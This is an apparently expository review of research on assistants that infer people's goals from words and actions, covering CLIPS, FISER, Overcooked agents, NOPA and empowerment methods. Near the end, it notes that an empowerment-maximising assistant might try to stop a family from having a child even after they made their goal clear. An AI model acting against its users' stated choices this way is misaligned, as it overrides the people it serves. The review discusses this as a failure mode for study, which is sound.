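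A learned reward can also be reused. If a household always wants its wormy apples in the compost, one question at the start will serve for years, so asking it too early matters little. In the wormy-apple example, the single policy has an advantage mainly when preferences change from task to task or when there are too many possible questions to ask in advance. A designer can also repeat the learning stage every evening to update the reward, which gives some of the benefit of continuous learning while keeping each stage simple.

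Designers can test a separate reward function before any system acts on it. They can have it score two possible day trips and correct it if the result is absurd. They can't check Woodward and colleagues' assistant this way, because what it has inferred about the fruit is spread through a neural network's memory. This problem comes from that kind of network more than from goal inference. Designers can inspect the Bayesian Learner's probabilities at every step, while a reward function that is a large neural network is hard to read, even though they can test it on examples.

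Testing also can't cover every situation where the system will later use the reward. De Peuter and Kaski point out that a system acting alone on an uncertain reward has to be more cautious than an advisor, because it can't rely on the user to stop a bad decision.

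## Ambiguous instructions: literal following against inference from words and actions

People usually ask for help in words and leave out what they expect the listener to work out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared an assistant that follows such requests literally with CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which infers the person's goal. Their study includes a true command-following baseline, which the kitchen and trip-planning experiments lacked.

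### How CLIPS interprets a request

CLIPS models the user as someone who has a goal, plans how both partners will reach it, carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. The user is treated as only roughly rational, which allows for mistakes.

At some point the user says part of the plan aloud. To model this, CLIPS looks several steps ahead in the plan and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. It takes a small random selection of these as the command the user might have in mind. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the user's words. The language model doesn't infer the goal or choose the assistant's actions itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older models that weren't trained to follow instructions, because models with that training tend to give overconfident probabilities.

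For each goal g, Bayes' rule now has an extra factor for the user's words (the sign ∝ leaves out the rescaling):

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × P(user's actions | g) × P(user's words | g).

In one puzzle, the user wants one of four gems. After walking a few steps, the user says "Can you pass me the red key?", but there are three red keys, numbered 1, 2 and 4. The user needs Key 2 to reach the yellow gem. The probabilities below and the keys for the other gems are illustrative. Each gem starts with a probability of 0.25.

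| Gem | Red key needed | P(steps) | P(request) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Key 2 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Red | Key 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Blue | Key 4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Green | None | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The request alone would leave three gems equally likely, and the steps alone would leave yellow and green tied at about 0.44. Together they point to the yellow gem.

The assistant then chooses the action that it expects to waste the fewest steps. If fetching the wrong key wastes 10 steps, choosing Key 2 wastes an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 steps, and choosing any other key wastes an average of 9. A literal follower that picks a red key at random wastes an average of 6.7 steps. One that takes the nearest red key does well only if that key is Key 2.

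Averaging over goals also helps when the user's goal remains uncertain. In another puzzle, the user asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigned the blue gem a higher probability of being the goal than the green one, but it opened the door that gave access to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and then acts as if that goal were correct. This version opened the riskier door 66% of the time. Across all the puzzles, its plans were 9% longer than those of the standard version.

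The standard version of CLIPS can still be confident about the wrong goal. In one puzzle, the user's actions were a poor way of reaching their real goal, so CLIPS inferred a different one and gave the wrong help. The version that picks a goal at random sometimes succeeded on that puzzle.

### The assistant's own inaction

An assistant that is unsure of the goal often waits, and it can badly mislead itself if it counts its own waiting as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose the user is equally likely to want either of two gems. The user can reach the first alone, but the second is behind a locked door, and a joint plan to get it would have the assistant set off for the key immediately. The assistant waits for three steps because it doesn't yet know which gem the user wants. If the probability of waiting at each step is 0.9 under the plan for the first gem and 0.2 under the plan for the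 second, the probability of waiting for all three steps is 0.729 under the first plan and 0.008 under the second. The assistant's belief that the user needs the key therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.01. It now has even less reason to move, and each further step of waiting makes the error worse.

This calculation would be correct for an outside observer watching two partners who both know the plan. The observer can use both partners' actions:

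P(g) × P(user's action, assistant's action | g).

But the assistant waited because of its own uncertainty, not because the user's plan told it to. Its waiting therefore carries no information about the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the problem with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It distinguishes an action that someone sets deliberately from one that they merely observe. Writing the assistant's action as do(action) removes its probability from the update and leaves only

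P(g) × P(user's action | g).

In the example, the belief now stays at 0.5 until the user does something informative. The assistant still accounts for changes its actions have made, such as a door it has opened, and can still learn from the user's pauses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that some earlier work on cooperation used the outside observer's formula for agents that were themselves taking part.

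### Keys, doors and dinner tables

The tests covered 30 puzzles in Doors, Keys & Gems, the grid game in the examples above, and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator where the assistant helps to lay tables and collect ingredients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote them to cover several kinds of incomplete speech. Some requests could refer to several objects, some mentioned only part of what the user needed, and some described a division of labour, such as "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" In each test, a simulated user acted and spoke, and the assistant then had to help without further updating its belief.

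The literal follower used a language model to match the request to the commands possible in the current situation. In the table, plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer.

| Assistant | Puzzles: probability given to true goal | Puzzles: plan length | Household: probability given to true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Inference from words alone | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
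| Inference from actions alone | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal follower | – | 1.54–1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

Literal following also required 52% to 58% more effort from the user than CLIPS did, measured by the user's own actions. The literal follower performed about the same whether it chose among matching keys at random or took the most efficient option. The version of CLIPS that inferred goals from words alone did better than both, although it received the same sentence. Much of CLIPS's advantage therefore came from treating the request as part of a plan, and the rest came from using the user's earlier actions.

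The comparison of plan lengths favours CLIPS in one respect. Once the literal follower had carried out the command, the experiment's rules stopped it from moving in the puzzles or picking anything up in the household, and the user had to finish alone. CLIPS could keep helping, so if a user asked for one red key but needed two, it brought both. This is a real benefit of knowing the goal, but some of the difference might disappear if the literal follower could receive a second command.

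Inference from actions alone also did badly partly because the assistants stopped learning when the user spoke. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep updating, the plans of the assistant that used only actions were 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS in the puzzles, instead of 68%. In the household problems, its plans were 3% longer, while those of CLIPS with continued updating were 12% longer because the assistant and the simulated user got stuck reacting to each other in one problem. On these tasks, an instruction was most valuable early on, since an assistant that could keep watching recovered much of the same information later.

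A hundred people in the United States also each judged 15 of the puzzles. They saw the user's actions and the instruction, then chose which gems the user might want and how the assistant should help. CLIPS's inferences about the goal correlated at 0.93 with the average human answer, and its choices of help correlated at 0.96. The literal followers' choices of help correlated at 0.47 and 0.54. CLIPS chose the best help more reliably than the average participant did. None of the participants worked with an assistant, so the study doesn't measure how much effort CLIPS would save a real user.

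GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did worst, with correlations of about 0.1. It received a still image of each puzzle, whereas CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the map. GPT-4V misplaced objects in its answers and sometimes referred to labels that didn't exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it might have done much better with a symbolic description. Its score is therefore better evidence of how well a 2023 model could read a map than of whether language models can interpret ambiguous requests.

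CLIPS also had a list of possible goals that always included the right one. The list had four gems in the puzzles and 6 to 12 tasks in each household problem. With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so inference from actions alone and GPT-4V barely beat chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also specified by hand which actions people would mention. They acknowledge that CLIPS becomes impractical as the number of goals and possible commands grows, because it checks each one in turn.

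### Naming the goal before acting

A neural network can learn likely goals from examples instead of checking a list. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network does better when it explicitly predicts the goal before acting. In the paper's main example, someone who has been putting books into a box says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The paper's method, FISER, first predicts what the user wants the robot to do, such as handing over a particular book, then plans the robot's movements from that prediction instead of from the ambiguous sentence.

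The tests used HandMeThat, a set of simulated household episodes written as text. Level 1 instructions are unambiguous. At level 2, the user's earlier actions reveal what they mean. At level 3, the meaning also depends on why the user chose particular words. For example, if there are books all over the room but only one coat, and both a book and the coat are on the sofa, "that from the sofa" probably means the book, since someone who wanted the coat could have asked for "the coat". At level 4, the available evidence isn't enough to determine what the user means, although knowing what people usually want may help.

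None of the baselines followed instructions literally. The plain versions had the same record of the user's actions and chose the robot's actions directly from that record and the instruction. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each system did what the user wanted.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
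| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt with advice on the task | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, FISER prompt | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small network, straight to actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Small network, FISER | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |

The FISER prompt helped GPT-4 Turbo on the ambiguous instructions but not on the unambiguous ones, as one would expect if the benefit came from inferring the goal. The cause is less clear for the small network. FISER improved its success rate even at level 1, where there was no hidden meaning to infer. Wan and colleagues had also trained it on extra labels that gave the user's intended task. When they used those labels but trained the network as a single system, success at level 2 rose to 74%, the same as with the full method, but success at level 1 fell slightly. So the labels seem to explain the improvement at level 2, while the gain at level 1 came from training the planning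 stage separately.

When the small network also predicted the user's wider plan, its success rate rose to 51% at level 4 but fell to 72% at level 1. Wan and colleagues think the extra prediction helped the network learn what users tend to want, but took capacity away from planning on easy tasks.

The network did better than people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned which goals the simulated users tend to have. That knowledge may not carry over to a real household. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed because it lacked this knowledge. It once fetched a radish for someone making soup, a sensible guess, but none of the benchmark's soup goals included radishes. The model also made planning errors. Even after Wan and colleagues removed every irrelevant object, it succeeded less than 85% of the time.

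In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) prompted GPT-4 to identify which norms of cooperative conversation an instruction broke before responding to it. The norms came from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should say enough, say what is true, stay relevant and be clear. The assistant filled in the gap if an instruction left something out, and asked a clarifying question if the instruction was false, irrelevant or ambiguous.

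Saad and colleagues used 25 of the CLIPS grids with 55 instructions, 20 of which were clear. The version with norms chose the right actions 95% of the time, compared with 75% for a version without them. In one case, the user asked for "the red keys" when there were three red keys and two red doors on the route to the gem. The version with norms fetched two keys, and the other fetched one.

This baseline's prompt also encouraged GPT-4 to work out what the user intended rather than follow instructions literally, and its examples included clarifying questions. The study therefore tests whether a checklist of norms improves inference that the model was already attempting. One of the three researchers scored all the responses, including for relevance and clarity, so an independent check would make the result more convincing. The checklist also led the assistant to treat some clear instructions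 as incomplete.

These language models are all old now, and a more capable one may infer the goal without special prompting. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence. It tested FISER prompts on 400 HandMeThat episodes with four models, from the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to GPT-5. It compared FISER, which has the model reason about the goal in set stages, with CEMIR, which instead gives the model a generated description and picture of each step the user took. The pictures added no evidence, because the text already listed every relevant object.

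Results depended mainly on how capable the model was and how ambiguous the instruction was. The methods showed no statistically significant difference for any model at any level. This is weak evidence that models can do without FISER's separate goal step, since CEMIR did about as well with a different kind of help. But each comparison used only 100 episodes, so it could have missed a modest difference. Testing GPT-5 with a plain prompt would better show whether it needs either kind of help.

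### When nobody supplies the goals

Someone shopping for a cake may first ask for ingredients, then say the cake is for 12 people, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy. No designer could list all such goals in advance, and they change during the conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to this situation by replacing the single fixed goal θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink or change as people talk.

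The GOOD system uses a language model to propose possible goals after each exchange and remove those that no longer fit. In one version, a language model picks the most likely set of goals. In the other, it compares the sets in pairs, and the system uses each set's share of wins to estimate how likely that set is and tracks the uncertainty of the estimate. The system bases its next action on a set with many wins, and may continue the conversation if a set's estimate is uncertain.

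Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. One baseline made decisions from the full conversation, and another from a summary of it. Both could use what the user had said earlier, so neither was a literal follower. In all three areas, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the final result, while using somewhat more computation per exchange. This is a modest finding because GOOD had several versions, and so more chances to score well.

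Language models scored the assistants. In a small check, their ratings of the assistants' actions correlated with human ratings at 0.99 for part of the shopping test and 0.85 for part of the robot test. GOOD's much larger lead on interpretability is less informative, because the scoring rules penalised any system that didn't display its goals.

In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidate answers in pairs helped only when the right answer was already on the list. In that case, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right 33% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that simply answered from the full question. For CLIPS, the right answer was always on the list.

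## Cooking and household partners who receive no instructions

People who cook together often work in silence, each watching the other and adjusting. An assistant that replaces one of them may know what the team is making but not what its partner will do next, or it may not know what the partner wants. Cooking games tend to mix these two problems. Both require a model of how people act, which the assistant uses either to predict its partner's next action from a known goal or to infer an unknown goal from the partner's actions.

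These experiments compare assistants with people working alone, with helpers that pursue the wrong goal or act at random, and with agents trained on different assumptions about their partner. None has a command-following baseline, and in most of them nobody gives commands.

### Overcooked: a known goal and an unfamiliar partner

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied prediction without goal inference. They built a simple version of Overcooked, a video game about chefs who share a kitchen. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both players 20 points. Both know from the start that only serving soup earns points, so the experiment can't show whether inferring goals helps.

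The game has five kitchens:

- Cramped Room, where the players easily bump into each other;
- Asymmetric Advantages, where each player is better placed for different jobs;
- Coordination Ring, where the players must get round a circular path without blocking each other;
- Forced Coordination, where neither player can make and serve a soup alone;
- Counter Circuit, where passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

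A standard way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent slips. When players share a reward, a partner's mistakes hurt them both. In the cooperative example, an agent aims for 8 points, assuming its partner will play perfectly, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

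To train an agent for human partners, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They used behaviour cloning on one set to make a human model, then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. The trained agent approximates a best response to the model. A second model, cloned from the other set, stood in for a person during testing. The baselines were a self-play agent, an agent trained within a small population of other agents, and an imitator, which was the first human model used directly as an assistant.

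The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled even to match the imitator. The agent trained with the human model did better than all of them.

A test of planning programs in two kitchens showed that this advantage can be fragile. A planner did well when it knew exactly how its simulated human partner would act, but when it relied on the other human model, cloned from different games, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from the players' choices to make planning feasible, so nothing broke the loops.

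Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because players were mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

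The difference was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated person couldn't do. In Coordination Ring, for example, self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave in. The agent trained with the human model sometimes kept to its own route and sometimes followed the person's. The score doesn't include the effort people put into adapting, so it probably understates how much easier that agent was to work with.

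The study with people didn't include the imitator. In some kitchens, a person paired with the agent trained with the human model outscored two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues infer that this agent would also have beaten the imitator in those kitchens, since imitators rarely outperform the people they copy.

Another possible explanation is that the cloned partner behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent practised in more varied situations and became more robust. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because training with a population of agents should also increase robustness, but it didn't help here. However, their population had only three agents.

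*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that human models cloned from these recordings reproduced only part of the range of ways real people divide the work. It measured this division by each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put into pots. An agent can therefore do well with a cloned partner and still meet unfamiliar styles of play when it works with people. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) addresses this by training a generative model of partners on simulated agents, recordings of people, or both, then drawing many different practice partners from it.

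In a user study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people each played six rounds with different agents. One kitchen lets players prepare two dishes with different ingredients, so an agent may also have to work out which dish its partner has started. This restores some of the uncertainty that Carroll and colleagues left out.

### Inferring who is doing which job

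In *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the cooks all know the recipe, but they can't communicate and don't know which part of it the others are working on. Each cook therefore has to infer the others' sub-tasks, such as chopping the lettuce, rather than their final goal.

Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for every way of assigning the cooks to the available sub-tasks. After each move, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that people act roughly rationally, and then acts on the most likely assignment. Suppose two cooks have a tomato and a lettuce to chop. There are four assignments, because both cooks may work on the same vegetable. If each assignment starts at 0.25 and the partner makes a move that is three times as likely for someone working on the lettuce as for someone working on the tomato, the two assignments with the partner on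 the lettuce rise to 0.375 each and the other two fall to 0.125 each.

The agent can't tell from its partner's move whether to help with the lettuce or take the tomato. Bayesian Delegation helps break such ties by starting with higher probabilities for assignments that the cooks can complete sooner. The agent also counts its own moves as evidence, as an outside observer would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against this when a helper is trying to discover someone's private goal. But here the cooks share a goal and need to arrive at the same division of labour from a history they can all see.

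Wang and colleagues tested the method on three recipes in three kitchens, against four baselines. The first never updated its starting probabilities, and the second updated them but began with all assignments equally likely. The third excluded the possibility of two cooks working on the same sub-task. The fourth, a greedy agent, ignored its partner and did whatever it could finish soonest. The table gives the average number of time steps to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100.

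| Agent | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| No updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| No shared sub-tasks | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The agent that never updates its starting probabilities is otherwise identical to Bayesian Delegation, so comparing the two is the best test of how much inference contributes. Learning from the partner's actions reduced the time taken by about 6% with two cooks and 16% with three. Good starting probabilities reduced it more. They made much less difference when the agent worked with a different type of partner, perhaps because one cook with sensible starting probabilities was enough to organise the pair.

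Inference was most useful when the cooks had to agree on an order of work. Cooks can assemble a salad in three different orders, and neither cook can make it alone in a kitchen completely divided by a counter. Cooks that didn't learn often got stuck there, each holding an item that had to be combined with the other's. With Bayesian Delegation, one cook could put its item down and let the other continue.

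Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked what each cook was doing. The answers matched Bayesian Delegation's inferences better than any baseline's. This shows that the agent interprets actions somewhat as people do, but not that people would find it a good partner, because none of the participants cooked with it.

### Learning the goal from one demonstration

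In household experiments, the goal itself is hidden from the helper. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) used VirtualHome, the household simulator in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later tested spoken requests. The helper first watches a simulated person do a task once, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The two then do the same task together in a different apartment. The helper infers the goal from the demonstration and doesn't revise it afterwards, so the system has two stages, like those that learn a reward before they act.

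A neural network inferred the goals. On tasks of a single kind, such as setting a table or washing dishes, 85% of the requirements it inferred were correct (precision 0.85), and it found 96% of the real requirements (recall 0.96). A helper that used these inferred goals to plan its actions was effective, though a version that was given the true goal did better.

The same planner with a randomly chosen goal was worse than no helper. It often undid the person's work, for instance by moving an object that the person had just put in the right place. The random goal conflicted with the person's goal in 40% of all tasks, and in 65% of those that involved putting away groceries or setting out a meal. A helper that took random actions made no significant difference to the result. It sometimes helped by accident, for instance by opening a cupboard, which let the person see what was inside. The planner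 did more harm than this helper because it was capable enough to carry out the wrong goal.

The network did much worse on tasks that combined two kinds of activity, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, where its precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.64. *Watch-And-Help* gives an average speed-up of 0.21 on these tasks. Speed-up is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one, so a task that takes 121 steps alone takes 100 with help at this speed-up. But the pair finished within the 250-step limit only 88.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the person alone. The average speed-up doesn't show that the share of unfinished tasks more than doubled.

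Twelve people then took the simulated person's place in 90 trials, working with the planner, a version that learned part of its strategy by reinforcement learning, or the planner with a random goal. The three helpers ranked in the same order as in simulation, and people's ratings of the helpers' helpfulness and understanding of the goal agreed with the measured results.

Real people coped better than the simulated person with the helper that had the wrong goal. The simulated person could spend the whole task competing with the helper over the same object, whereas real people noticed the conflict and finished other parts of the task first, so they succeeded more often. They still had to put effort into working out what the helper was doing and planning around it.

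### Inferring the goal during the task

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removes the demonstration. The helper has to infer the goal while the person is working, and it can start helping before it is certain. The five kinds of household task allow 661 different goals, far more than the four gems in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles but still few enough to list.

Checking every goal at every step would be slow, so NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 likely goals. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the prediction, NOPA discards that proposal. For instance, if the person walks towards the dishwasher, NOPA soon discards proposals that require only the apples nearby. When no proposals are left, or when the predictions run out, the network generates 20 more.

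The helper then looks for a useful step that many of the surviving proposals share. In simplified form, it gives each possible step e the value

V(e) = p(e) × (steps saved) − (helper's steps) − (penalty for disturbing the home),

where p(e) is the share of proposals that need e, and the steps saved are those the person would need minus those the helper would need, or zero if the helper would be slower.

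Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the proposals need plates, but half put them on the kitchen table and half on the coffee table. Taking the plates to the kitchen table would take the person 30 steps and the helper 10, so the value of the helper doing it is 0.5 × (30 − 10) − 10 = 0. Picking up the plates would take the person 20 steps, and the helper could hand them over in 8. Every proposal includes that step, so its value is (20 − 8) − 8 = 4. If both choices disturb the home equally, the helper should hand over the plates and let the person choose the table. This avoids most of the harm of a wrong guess without asking a question.

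NOPA can also correct itself. If it has picked up a fork and then infers that the person needs no more forks, it puts the fork back. A version without this ability was only slightly slower, but it caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. Measuring speed-up alone would mostly miss this difference, even though it matters to anyone who has to tidy up afterwards.

In simulation, NOPA achieved a higher speed-up than every baseline. The most informative baseline acted only on the goal to which the network assigned the highest probability. NOPA's lead over it grew when the network was trained on 300 example tasks instead of 6,000, so considering several goals helped most when the network's predictions were poor. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speed-up of 1.29, which would cut a task of 229 steps to 100.

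The test favoured NOPA in two ways. The person and the helper could both see everything in the home, which removed the searching that took up part of the time in *Watch-And-Help*. The same built-in planner controlled the simulated person and predicted the person's next steps, so the helper's model of the person was close to correct by design.

Puig and colleagues then ran 40 trials with 10 people who hadn't used the system before. Some worked alone, and others worked with NOPA, with the helper that acted on the most likely goal, or with a helper that had a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated person, and NOPA's speed-up didn't differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.40). The comparison covered only 10 tasks, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed, but it does show that NOPA's lead didn't depend entirely on a partner that followed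 the planner.

A helper that knows the goal may still divide the work badly if it doesn't know the person's physical limits. For someone who can't reach a high shelf, fetching the object on that shelf may save more effort than fetching the nearest one. In *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), the simulated person may be in a wheelchair or unable to reach high places. The helper has to infer both the goal and these limits by following the person around, seeing only what is visible from its own position. The benchmark has eight indoor and outdoor tasks, and one of its helpers combines a language model with a model of the person's behaviour.

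Language-model helpers can also talk to their partner, which may resolve uncertainty that remains after watching the person, but messages take the person's attention. *GOMA* (2024) compared its assistant with CoELA, a language-model agent, in VirtualHome tasks where the person and the assistant could message each other. Its 12 participants rated how helpful each assistant was, how well it understood their goal, and whether it communicated more than necessary. The experiments without messages don't measure unnecessary communication, because their helpers can interrupt people only by getting in the way.

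### Keeping the person's options open

If wrong guesses do so much harm, an assistant might do better not to guess. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) proposed helping people by increasing their empowerment, defined as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. If moving a box out of a doorway raises that number from four to eight, the person's empowerment rises from 2 to 3 bits. This increase doesn't depend on which room the person wants to enter, so the assistant can move the box without knowing where they are going.

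Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long, so Du and colleagues used a quicker approximation. They describe their method as the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. It didn't outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal, and they present it mainly as an option for when the goal is hard to infer.

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measured instead how much the person's present action reveals about the future:

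I(a_H; s⁺ | s),

the mutual information between the action a_H and a later state s⁺, given the present state s. Suppose a person turns left or right equally often. If left leads to the kitchen and right to the bedroom, the action carries 1 bit of information about where the person will end up. If a box blocks the way right and both choices lead to the kitchen, it carries none. The assistant learns to maximise the total of this quantity over time, with later steps counting for less.

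The calculation uses what the person actually does, not everything they could do. This makes it easier to learn from experience, but it also means that an action the assistant could have predicted with certainty contributes nothing, however useful it is to the person.

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a roughly rational person's average reward, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The average covers rewards spread evenly across every state of the world, and the person must be able to reach all of those states eventually. The result therefore doesn't guarantee help with any one person's goal, such as setting a table for three, which involves very few of the states that a kitchen can be in.

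The first test of ESR used a grid where a simulated person had to reach a goal among movable blocks. With two blocks, ESR and AvE did about equally well in the end, though ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The baselines that inferred the person's goal or reward failed on every version except the easiest.

They then used three Overcooked kitchens, with a cloned human model as the partner. The table gives the average reward.

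| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in each kitchen, but the reward-inference assistant was a weak baseline. It scored about the same as random actions in two kitchens and far below them in Cramped Room. A method that performs worse than chance has probably failed to learn the task, so ESR's higher scores don't show that empowerment is better than competent goal inference. Myers and colleagues also didn't test the assistants with real people.

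NOPA's results instead favor inferring the goal. One of its baselines, inspired by empowerment, sampled possible goals at random and performed the step that was useful for the largest number of them. It gave only a small speed-up, and Puig and colleagues concluded that effective household help requires inferring the goal. They tested their own adaptation of empowerment rather than AvE itself, so neither experiment compares the best version of each approach.

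The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. On the grid, clearing a path helps with most destinations, so an assistant can do a lot without knowing which one the person wants. In a home, people differ in which objects they need, how many and where, and few steps are useful for all goals. While the goal is still uncertain early in a task, NOPA gives similarly general help by handing over plates that every likely goal requires. Its help becomes more specific as evidence accumulates.

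An assistant that only preserves options can also work against people who want to give some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them with fewer holiday options. An assistant that maximised empowerment might try to stop them from having the child, even if they had made their goal clear.

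## Minecraft building from instructions: asking or building on a guess

A helper that receives instructions can do something that most of the cooking and household partners couldn't: ask what the user meant. Researchers have studied this choice in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. One player, the architect, knows what the finished structure should look like but can't place blocks. The other, the builder, places the blocks but has to learn from the architect what to build, so the hidden goal θ is the target structure. (The house-building study of 2025 also uses Minecraft, but its users give no instructions.)

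### The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus

Much of this work uses the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier published in 2019. It contains 509 conversations, each between two people playing an architect and a builder. According to *MDC-R* (2025), the architect could see the target structure and everything the builder did, while the builder saw only the building area, a grid 11 cells wide, 11 deep and 9 high. They communicated by text chat, and either could ask questions.

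According to *BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the builder has 20 blocks in each of six colours, and each new block must touch the ground or another block. Neither player can see cell coordinates, so architects use phrases such as "behind the 7 from your perspective". The task is complete when the structure matches the target, wherever it stands and whichever way it faces.

*Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (Shi, Feng and Lipani, 2022) sorts builders' 4,904 messages into eight types. In 914 of them, the builder asked about an instruction ("What color?"), and in 252 about the task as a whole ("What are we building?"). In another 1,021, the builder asked the architect to check something the builder had already done ("Is this the cross you wanted?"). Builders therefore checked a guess almost as often as they asked for clarification.

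### What one question removes

Suppose the architect says "put three red blocks next to the tower", and the tower is a single column in the middle of an otherwise empty area. To keep the count small, consider only straight lines of three blocks, with at least one block on the ground touching the tower. On each side of the tower, the builder could:

- stack the blocks against it (one way);
- lay them in a row leading away from it (one way);
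- lay them in a row alongside it, with the first, middle or last block touching it (three ways).

That makes five placements on each of four sides, or 20 in all. If they are equally likely, the builder has a 5% chance of guessing the right one. The table shows how much one question would help.

| Question | Placements left | Chance of then guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5% |
| Stacked or flat? | 4 or 16 | 10% |
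| Stacked, leading away or alongside? | 4, 4 or 12 | 15% |
| Which side? | 5 | 20% |

When all placements are equally likely, the builder's chance of guessing right after asking a question is the number of possible answers divided by the number of placements. Asking about the side is best here because it has four possible answers. If the builder also asks whether the blocks should be stacked, lead away or go alongside, the chance rises to 60%.

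In a real game, some placements are much more likely than others. If three blue blocks already lead away from the left of the tower, the architect may well want a matching red row on the right. Suppose the builder gives that placement a probability of 0.7. A wrong guess takes six extra actions to fix, three to remove the blocks and three to place them again, so guessing adds an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 actions if the architect's correction is clear. A builder might reasonably build the row and ask "like that?", as the people in the corpus often did, though guessing is riskier when a mistake takes longer to undo.

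### Builders that only execute

The earliest automated builders for the corpus couldn't ask questions. They used the conversation and the blocks already in place to predict which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. These systems are the closest here to a command-following baseline, but they may have learned some goal inference from the people they imitated.

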